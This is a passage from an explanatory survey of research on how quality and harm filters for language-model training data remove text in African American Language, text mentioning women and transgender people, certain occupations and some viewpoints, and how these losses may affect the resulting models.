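Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one school has 2,000 students and is in a wholly urban county where 70% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 250 students and is in a wholly rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 15 points between their average scores. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

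Subject and style have larger effects on individual articles. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election would score 35 points above one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling an article's length raised it by nine. The comparison between schools did not control for subject, so some of the social gap may come from what their students write about.

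The higher scores for writing from well-resourced schools may not just reflect better writing. As noted earlier, the scores did not track factual reliability or literary prizes. The team also scored 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam and found only a weak correlation (0.12) between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades. The essay question affected the scores far more than the grade did. Among essays with the same grade, those about whether advertisements exaggerate scored nearly 70 points higher than those about whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experience.

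Later work sometimes overstates what Gururangan and colleagues showed. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites their study as showing that quality filters disproportionately reject text in non-standard varieties. Gururangan and colleagues measured where schools were and how wealthy the surrounding areas were, but did not test which variety of English the students wrote.

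### Websites whose authors describe themselves

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten filters and 10.3 million websites. The team extracted site owners' interests, occupations and countries from "about me" and "about us" pages, then ran the filters on a different page from each site. Six of the filters were for quality and four were for identifying English pages.

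Because the filters score pages on different scales, the team compared which pages each would remove if it cut roughly the lowest-scoring tenth, and which would remain if it kept only the top tenth. A filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would remove about 10% of every group in the first case and keep about 10% in the second.

| Reference texts for the filter | Hit hardest when the bottom tenth goes | Favoured most when only the top tenth stays |
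|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | home inspectors (33% removed), realtors (24%) | correspondents (38% kept), game developers (37%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | home inspectors (31%), residential property specialists (27%) | game developers (43%), game designers (39%) |
| Wikipedia | wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) | laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) |
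| Pages that Wikipedia cites | quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) | correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) |

The pattern matches the subjects of the reference texts. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about software and games, and Wikipedia has many articles on the performing arts. Lucy and colleagues conclude that these filters partly select for subject, and in their regressions subject usually had a stronger effect on quality scores than region did. A home inspector's page may score low mainly because few people on Reddit or Wikipedia write about home inspection.

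Other results suggest that filters don't simply reward status. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score slightly lower, but pages' scores were not significantly related to their country's economic output. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages under every filter, and under nearly every filter when the subject was the same. The team had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

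Region mattered most for the filters that identify English. One of them, CLD2, which was used to build an earlier open corpus called the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages or offered translations. Others were in English but contained names of products, people and places that the program misclassified. Asian pages had the lowest scores from all four language filters even after the team accounted for subject and length. The team had already excluded any page that a first detector gave a 50% or lower chance of being English, so the losses in a full crawl may be greater.

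Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in sequence. They also chose not to infer race, which people seldom state on such pages, so their results provide little evidence of how the filters affect African American Language.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues ran an automatic detector over 12 mostly English corpora, sampling the four largest, and counted the documents for which African American Language (AAL) was the most likely label. The table gives seven of the results.

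| Corpus | Main filtering for quality | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | light | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | rules | 0.12% |
| C4 | rules | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | classifier trained on instructions and Reddit explanations | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | rating of educational value | 0.0009% |

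Most of these corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, and C4's list of "bad words" also removes AAL text. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu is more informative, because they differ only in the educational filter. The share of documents labelled AAL fell about thirtyfold, so such a document was roughly a thirtieth as likely as the average document to pass the filter.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on equal numbers of documents that the detector had labelled AAL or WME with at least 80% confidence. The documents came from RedPajama-v2, a pool of web text published for experiments with filtering. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores and so were more likely to remove them. These 13 included alternatives to the FineWeb-Edu classifier with several different designs. Some compare pages with reference texts, and others use a language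 model to judge quality.

#### How often the detector is wrong

The detector learned from tweets and the demographics of the places they came from, but web pages are often very different from tweets. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4. They largely agreed on which texts contained AAL but hardly agreed on which were suitable for a model to produce. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts to which the detector gave a 50–60% probability of being AAL, and in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

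The corpora may therefore contain even less AAL than the table shows, although the detector could also have missed AAL that doesn't resemble tweets. False positives are a bigger problem for the test of 16 filters, which used only high-confidence documents. In C4, only about 30% of the documents above the 80% mark contained AAL. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the documents labeled AAL in the test contained none, and a low score may have been correct for a list of rappers' names. False positives could also account for part of the thirtyfold drop in FineWeb-Edu.

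Length is another possible explanation. The documents labelled AAL were about a third shorter on average than those labelled WME, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters they modelled gave longer pages higher scores. The count of 13 out of 16 is good evidence that filters disfavour the kind of page the detector labels AAL, but weaker evidence that they disfavour the dialect itself.

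Two of the three exceptions are also surprising because they use Wikipedia, which is written in WME, as their reference for good text. They may be exceptions because filters trained on Wikipedia tend to favour pages about music and film, as *AboutMe* showed. Deas and colleagues could classify only 5% of the websites behind AAL documents in C4, but most of those were entertainment sites. The detector might classify a page full of musicians' names as AAL, and the filter might score it highly because it resembles an encyclopedia entry. Filters that combined Wikipedia with books and popular web pages still gave the AAL documents lower scores.

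#### Filters or sources?

A second experiment used AAL from known sources: 11,787 passages from recorded conversations, 50,000 tweets and 10,000 song lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics. Using known sources avoids some of the detector's mistakes, but the experiment had no matching WME conversations, tweets and lyrics, so it cannot show whether filters treat the two varieties differently.

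It does suggest that everyday AAL might survive filtering fairly well if it were in the crawl. Transcripts of conversation are rare online, so Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may affect the representation of AAL more than filters do. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is consistent with this, since the detector labelled fewer than one document in 500 as AAL even with light filtering. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that over 30 million people speak AAL, but document counts needn't match numbers of speakers, because many people who speak AAL at home write their websites in WME. Still, changing the quality filter could not recover text that the crawler never reached.

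A comparison of two prestigious varieties, American and British English, gives some support to this view. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found that American forms were more common than British ones in all six corpora they studied. American spellings made up 73% of the total in Wikipedia, 75% in C4 and 77% in RefinedWeb. Wikipedia had not passed through a web quality filter, so filtering probably isn't the main cause of its imbalance. However, they did not compare any corpus before and after filtering, and the result may not apply to a stigmatised dialect.

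Collecting more of the same text would not necessarily help. Of the C4 documents that the detector labelled AAL, 12% shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features probably weren't written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-made, and others came from companies imitating AAL in advertisements ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). A model that learns the dialect from such pages may learn a caricature of its speakers.

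Developers bear some responsibility whether filters or sources exclude more AAL, because they control both. They can license transcripts or work with communities to collect writing, just as they can replace a classifier. But if sources are the main problem, removing every quality filter would still leave very little AAL in the data and would let in much more spam.

### From the corpus to the model

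In a rare test of what the educational filter does to a model, Penedo and colleagues measured how well their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb models were better at predicting AAL tweets and text from 4chan and misogynist forums, while the FineWeb-Edu models were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic writing. The filter thus made the models worse at predicting both a dialect and several kinds of abuse, even though its instructions cover only education.

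Predicting a dialect badly is a limit on ability, but other experiments measure something closer to values. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six open models generally preferred standard continuations even after text written in AAL. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten open models sentences with the same meaning in different varieties and measured which adjectives the models then predicted for a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated more negative adjectives with AAL and Nigerian Pidgin than with standard American English. Neither study traced the pattern to a filter.

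Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tried to find where in a model's development such gaps appear, using paired texts in AAL and standard English. They turned up at every stage:

- **Splitting text into tokens.** AAL needed about seven more tokens per hundred words. Splitting both versions into single characters did not consistently narrow the gap in the models' accuracy.
- **Pretraining.** Nine base models found AAL harder to predict. On average, they gave each token in the AAL version a little over half the probability they gave tokens in the standard version. Elle also calculated how training on each text would change a model's parameters. The changes from two versions of the same problem were less alike than those from two unrelated problems in standard English.
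- **Post-training.** Eight of ten reward models, which score answers during post-training, treated the two varieties differently. The direction varied with the task, so they could not reliably correct the earlier gap.
- **Use.** Putting a reasoning problem in AAL lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

The gap also appears in base models, so post-training cannot be its only cause. But Elle studied only finished models, and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when the disparities enter a model. Quality filters could produce them, and so could the scarcity of AAL online or its more varied spelling. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the same crawl with and without a given filter, as Penedo and colleagues did, and then repeat Elle's tests on text that AAL speakers had checked.

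## Harm filters and the communities they remove

Quality filters can unintentionally remove much of the text written in a dialect. Harm filters deliberately target abusive and sexual text, but much of the vocabulary of abuse also appears in writing by and about the people who suffer it. If someone shouts a slur at a gay man in the street, the insult, a newspaper's report of it and the man's own account may all contain the same word. A developer who objects to hatred has a reason to exclude the insult from a corpus, but not the report or the man's account.

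### Why filters confuse abuse with its targets

A word list cannot take account of who is writing or why. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the offence a slur causes depends on the speaker. A reclaimed racial slur causes less offence when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does. People can also write hatefully without using any listed word, for example through innuendo. A word list therefore removes harmless pages and keeps hateful ones, and lengthening or shortening the list mostly trades one error for the other.

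A classifier weighs all the words in a text, so in principle it could do better. But it learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with those comments. A 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that annotators who don't know AAL often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of minority groups appear unusually often in the toxic examples.

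The sampling problem arises even if every label is correct. Suppose 60% of the training comments that mention Muslims are abusive, compared with 5% of the web pages that mention them. A classifier trained on those comments may treat the word "Muslim" as evidence of toxicity wherever it appears. Better-informed annotators would help with mislabeled dialect, but correcting this error requires more training examples of harmless text about the same groups.

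### What the C4 word list removed

The best-studied harm filter is the list of "bad words" that Google used for C4. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In C4, a false alarm removes a whole page instead of one suggestion.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built the same way but without the list. The list cut the corpus by 8% in documents, from 395 million to 365 million, but by 21% in tokens, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed. Long pages, such as court judgments or long forum threads, have more chances to contain a listed word, and one word used in passing can get the whole page removed. If a listed word turned up at random once in every 5,000 words on average, a 400-word page would have an 8% chance of removal and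 a 1,400-word page a 24% chance.

To see what the removed documents were about, the team sorted a sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, while others covered medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care. The forum post about breastfeeding would probably have been in the infant care cluster.

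Of the 22 identity terms the team checked, those for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. These included "heterosexual", which suggests that the list mainly picks up sexual subject matter, whichever group a page is about. The team also read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned lesbians or gay men, and judged 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

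The differences between dialects were wider. Using the same tweet-trained detector that Deas and colleagues later applied to 12 corpora, the team estimated how much of each variety of English the list removed:

| Most likely variety of English | Documents removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American Language | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

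In 2025 Deas and colleagues repeated the count for African American Language (AAL) and found 447,032 AAL documents in the version of C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 in C4 itself. That is a loss of 37%, compared with 8% for the corpus as a whole.

#### Dialect or rap lyrics?

This detector often mistakes lists of musicians' names for AAL, so the gap might arise because the word list removes pages about hip-hop, whose lyrics contain many listed words. Deas and colleagues found that nearly 15% of AAL documents overlapped with hip-hop lyrics before filtering with the word list, and 12% did afterwards, in C4 itself. A rough calculation from their totals suggests that the list removed about half of the documents that overlapped with lyrics and about 35% of the rest. Lyrics therefore explain only a small part of the gap, although the collection of lyrics was incomplete.

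A separate test gave a similar result. The team ran a program that recognises grammatical constructions, such as the missing verb in "he running", and found that every AAL construction they tracked was rarer after filtering with the word list. The missing verb was the most common of these before filtering and far less common afterwards. Removing pages that only name rappers would not produce this pattern. The program was not designed for web text, so its counts are approximate.

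The list did remove some text that AAL speakers find objectionable. The three AAL speakers who checked samples judged texts inappropriate or stereotyped more often in the version of C4 made without the list. But in C4 itself they still found 29% of the AAL texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 25% stereotyped. Many of these contained listed words that the writers had respelled or masked with asterisks. The speakers agreed little on such judgments, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

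### Women, men and seven filters

The C4 audit covers one list and one corpus. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on the same text: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. They drew five samples from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program then found people's names and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The study uses "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and from minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

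An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
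| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

With the two origins combined, all five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, though the difference for Perspective API was tiny. Both quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate.

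Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women's underrepresentation worse. They are right about the direction, but the effect is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. Based on the figures in the table, they would account for 21.2% after the C4 word list and 24.7% after the Reddit-based quality filter. Using both filters would probably leave women with a larger share of the mentions than they had in the original crawl. Most of the imbalance comes from the web itself and from Wikidata, which has more entries on men.

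The averages also don't show which women appeared in the sentences the harm filters removed. For Western women, the most common occupation in those sentences was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Men's occupations were much the same in the removed sentences as in the whole sample. Much of the gap between men and women may therefore come from removing pornography, which Stranisci and Hardmeier accept isn't necessarily bad. A woman whose name appears on pornographic sites without her consent might welcome the removal.

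#### Different filters, different harms

The C4 list most often matched sexual words and "dick", which must sometimes have been a man's first name in sentences that name people. The Hatebase list is instead meant to catch racist and misogynist language, but its five most frequent matches included the phrase "married to".

The classifiers also disagreed. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the Dolma classifier 2,649. Profanity-check agreed with only 36% of the Dolma classifier's choices. Developers therefore choose a definition of harm when they choose a toxicity classifier, even if they pick the classifier for speed or convenience.

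Quality filters can't replace harm filters, because they keep flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. Of the sentences that at least one harm filter had flagged, the Reddit-based quality filter kept 69.3% and the Wikipedia-based one kept 90.5% (the figure in the paper's table, used here instead of the 93.5% in its text). These filters kept only 55% and 85% of all sentences, so flagged sentences became about 26% more common in what remained after the Reddit-based filter and about 6% more common after the Wikipedia-based one. This may be partly because books and journalism discuss sex, violence and racism.

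### The same groups, filtered twice

Developers also screen text after training, using guardrails. A guardrail is a separate model that checks what users ask and what the main model answers, and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four harm filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. If filters and guardrails both wrongly flag text about the same group, a model may learn little about that group and then be prevented from discussing it.

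| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
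| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The C4 word list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often than sentences about cisgender people and men. The guardrails come from different organisations, including Meta and Alibaba, and use different definitions of harm, so one company's policy can't explain the pattern. But the slur list flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people, and flagged sentences about men and women equally often. The two classifiers showed only small differences. The paper therefore overstates its findings when it claims that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups.

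#### What these flag rates measure

The percentages are far higher than in the earlier benchmark because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They don't show what share of all text about a group a filter would remove. Suppose a sample has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The four filters together flag 10 sentences about group A, including 8 flagged by the C4 list, and 100 sentences about group B, including 50 flagged by the list. By the audit's measure, the list's flag rate is 80% for group A and 50% for group B, even though the list removes more than six times as many sentences about group B.

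This selection could also inflate the guardrails' rates. Their verdicts agree with the C4 list considerably more than with the other three filters. If sentences about transgender people entered the set mainly because of the C4 list, the guardrails would flag many of them even without any tendency to penalise the group itself. The published rates also don't quite match the description of the set. If at least one filter had caught every sentence, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but those for cisgender people add up to 77%.

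The most extreme result was for Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% could mean that the three systems penalise the region, but a batch of near-identical sexual advertisements would produce the same rates. The description of the sample includes no step for removing duplicates.

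#### What two readers would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences by what harm could follow from keeping each one and what harm could follow from removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which the Dolma classifier had flagged as toxic, explained how doctors scrape rough skin to examine a wart.

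These percentages don't estimate how often filters are wrong in general. The team chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so at least one system must be wrong about each of those. Two students also can't represent the range of views on what is harmful. Their reasons show how hard some cases are. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 others because removal would make sex workers less visible. One of those 22 was an advertisement for "call girls" in Hyderabad, though it is far from obvious that such an advertisement represents the views of the women being sold.

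### Is "erasure" the right word?

Stranisci and colleagues call the pattern "epistemic erasure" and present it as a form of epistemic injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in a 2007 book, gave "epistemic injustice" its current meaning of wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice, as when a jury disbelieves an honest witness because the witness is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts a group needs to make sense of its own experience. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before it had a name.

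A harm filter can cause something close to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, because a classifier can reproduce its annotators' prejudices. If annotators mistake AAL for hostility, the classifier may discard a patient's account of a hospital visit because of prejudice against how people like the patient speak. The concept doesn't fit exactly, since nobody read the account and disbelieved it, and a filter based on a word list doesn't assess whether a writer is telling the truth.

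Hermeneutical injustice may be a better description. People who share an unusual experience often work out how to describe it on forums and personal sites. A filter that removes those discussions could leave a model explaining the experience only in outsiders' terms. Whether this happens depends on how much text survives elsewhere, which none of these audits measured.

Neither idea applies easily to text that only mentions a person or group. A sentence naming an actress is not her testimony, so removing it doesn't silence her. The benchmark of named people and most of the 2026 audit count text about groups, regardless of who wrote it. The dialect counts come closer to measuring who gets to speak, but only if the text the detector labels as AAL really is AAL.

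"Erasure" also suggests that something disappears completely. Most of the measured losses are partial, so "underrepresentation" better describes most of the effects of harm filters. The C4 list removed over a third of the documents labelled AAL and 4% of the mentions of women. FineWeb-Edu's educational filter cut the share of AAL documents far more sharply.

A rule like C4's removes every page that contains a listed word in its normal spelling, including every page that uses a listed slur as a community's reclaimed name for itself. Dodge and colleagues describe a further consequence for T5, the model for which Google built C4. Google derived T5's English vocabulary from the filtered corpus, where the word "sex" never occurred, so the model receives the word in two pieces, "s" and "ex".

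### What models lose and gain

#### Dialect and identity

Xu and colleagues tested the effects of several techniques for making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. One technique was to train GPT-2 further on only non-toxic comments. The others used a toxicity classifier or a second model to steer or select what GPT-2 wrote. The team then measured perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

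All the techniques reduced toxic output, but they also made the model worse at predicting harmless text, some kinds more than others. One kind of steering raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White Mainstream English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAL tweets as on versions of the same tweets in standard English. This ratio grew to almost 400 as the team increased the strength of another technique.

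Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets also found that writing quality fell more after prompts in AAL, and that all the modified models tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues argue that AAL speakers might have to switch to standard English to get useful answers.

None of these techniques filters a pretraining corpus, and the ratio of 400 comes from an extreme setting, but further training on non-toxic text works in a similar way to filtering. The labels came from comments released by Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective API. The Dolma classifier was also trained on a Jigsaw dataset, so a bias in one company's labelled comments could affect both filtering and later training.

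#### Recognising and producing abuse

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of C4. The unfiltered version was C4 without its original word-list filter, and the other versions were made from it. Some excluded documents that Perspective API scored above a given toxicity threshold, one applied the original word list, and an "inverse" version dropped the least toxic documents. The team then trained each model to recognise toxic text and tested how well it did. They also measured how often the models continued a prompt with something toxic. The table shows changes relative to the unfiltered version.

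| Filter applied to C4 | Data left | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4 word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Inverse filter | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

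A model trained on less abusive text produces less abuse but is also worse at recognising it. Most of the losses in recognition are small, but the strictest filter lowered the score on the hardest test from 84.2 to 75.6. That would matter for content moderation, where a missed insult reaches the person it was aimed at. Strict filtering also lowered scores on unrelated questions by 2.7% on average, though Longpre and colleagues note that the cause may be the smaller amount of training text.

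The C4 word list discarded 21% of the data, while the Perspective API classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, discarded 14% and reduced toxic output almost as much. The list takes less compute to run but has few other advantages to offset the text it removes. Longpre and colleagues did not test the models on dialects, so their results don't show how much African American Language (AAL) the classifier would remove.

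In a separate set of runs, removing the lowest-quality documents had the opposite effect from a harm filter, raising toxic output by 7% to 11%. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters remove a smaller share of text flagged as harmful than of other text.

#### The case for harm filters

The strongest reason to filter is that the communities who lose text are also the ones toxic models harm most. When Longpre and colleagues tested models with prompts about people of particular genders, races and religions, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% without a filter to 2.3% with the C4 list and 1.2% with the strictest Perspective API filter. For a gay teenager who asks a chatbot about coming out, a lower risk of abuse may matter more than a slight improvement in the chatbot's knowledge of gay slang.

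These figures probably overstate how well the filters work, because Perspective API both selected the training text and scored the output. If it wrongly scores some AAL as toxic, a model that has stopped producing AAL will appear less toxic. But a word list with no connection to Perspective API also reduced the scores, so using the same classifier twice can't explain all of the improvement.

Auditors of web text have made opposing recommendations about filtering. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists at all. Longpre and colleagues contrast this with the advice of Luccioni and Viviano, who found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text even after filtering and recommended stronger filters. Both recommendations can be right, because a crude filter can remove too much harmless text and still leave too much abuse.

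Longpre and colleagues suggest handling the two goals at different stages, by leaving toxic text in the corpus so that the model learns to recognise it, then using later training or steering to stop the model from producing it. They cite a 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues, which found that a toxicity classifier reduced toxic output more than filtering the training data did. The earlier argument that toxic pretraining text makes later detoxification easier also supports this approach. But steering with a classifier is one of the techniques that made GPT-2 much worse at predicting text about minorities, so moving detoxification to a later stage doesn't by itself protect them.

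#### Attitudes towards groups

How a model judges people matters more for its values than how well it predicts AAL or recognises insults. Dodge and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a corpus affects these judgements. They put 294,000 questions to a model pretrained on C4. Each question made the model choose between people of two ethnicities, for example by asking which of two women was a bad driver. The model's choices favoured Jewish people 67% of the time and Arab people 37%.

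C4 itself showed a similar but smaller difference. In paragraphs containing the word "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so the mix of sources affects how a corpus portrays a group.

Dodge and colleagues stress that they have not shown the text caused the model's preferences, and they did not test whether the word list made the gap larger or smaller. A harm filter would improve a group's portrayal if it mostly removed abuse, but worsen it if it removed the group's own frank conversations and kept hostile articles written in polite language.

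## Viewpoints removed by accident and by order

A filter that drops a group's own conversations can remove opinions as well as vocabulary. But a political, religious or moral view may also be missing from a corpus without any filtering, perhaps because few people posted it or because the sites that carried it blocked crawlers. A developer has full control over its filters, some control over its sources and almost none over what people write, so how far a missing view counts as the developer's choice depends on why it is missing.

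### Views that few people post

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of four open corpora. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|
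| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (pretraining of Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (midtraining of Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |

In tests on news articles, the labelling missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. All the corpora in the table had already gone through some selection, so the table doesn't show that right-leaning views are rare on the web.

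The same problem affects evidence about national outlooks. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports a 2021 test in which Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3, which had received little post-training, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. It altered United Nations documents less. The researchers attribute these changes to the weight of American sources in a corpus that was over 93% English. Their explanation is plausible, but the study is qualitative, and OpenAI's quality filter had also shaped the corpus.

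### Publishers that bar crawlers

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers generally respect these requests. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites now bar the crawler that gathers Common Crawl, so developers who use that dataset instead of crawling the web themselves also lose text from these sites.

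This gap is more about reliability than politics, since the reputable group included centre-left and centre-right outlets. Popularity may also explain part of it, because bigger sites have more staff to manage crawlers. Blocking also varies by country. *How many news websites block AI crawlers* found that 79% of the most widely used news sites in the United States were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, but only 20% of those in Mexico and Poland.

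For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues searched FineWeb for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. These range from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to controlled ones such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in the 2013 crawls and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. The researchers attribute that fall to publishers opting out of crawling.

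The controlled share of state media rose to 93% mainly because public broadcasters almost disappeared from the corpus. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages. Combining these shares gives a small rise for controlled outlets, from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the corpus, and a fall for independent ones, from about 0.22% to 0.01%. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 rating to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

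### Filters are the least-studied cause

To find out whether filters remove viewpoints, researchers could run a filter over a crawl and compare the opinions in the text it keeps with those in the text it removes. Researchers have made this comparison for dialects and mentions of women, but apparently no one has published one for political, religious or moral views. The school newspaper study came closest. It linked low scores to Republican areas, but the students may not have shared their neighbours' politics.

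Ceron and colleagues offer indirect evidence by comparing corpora that different teams had curated in different ways. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, they counted the documents in support (*S*) and in opposition (*O*) and calculated

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

A corpus with 300 documents for a policy and 100 against it scores 0.5. Across the eight issues, the corpora's scores had an average correlation of 0.96, which suggests that curation has little effect on a corpus's overall political direction, though it may affect how strongly the corpus leans. On economic liberalism and on openness in foreign policy, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 leaned about twice as far as The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the four.

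The corpora also have different sources, so filters may not explain even that difference. The scores are averages on eight broad issues, so none would noticeably change if a filter removed everything written by a small group, such as a pacifist religious community.

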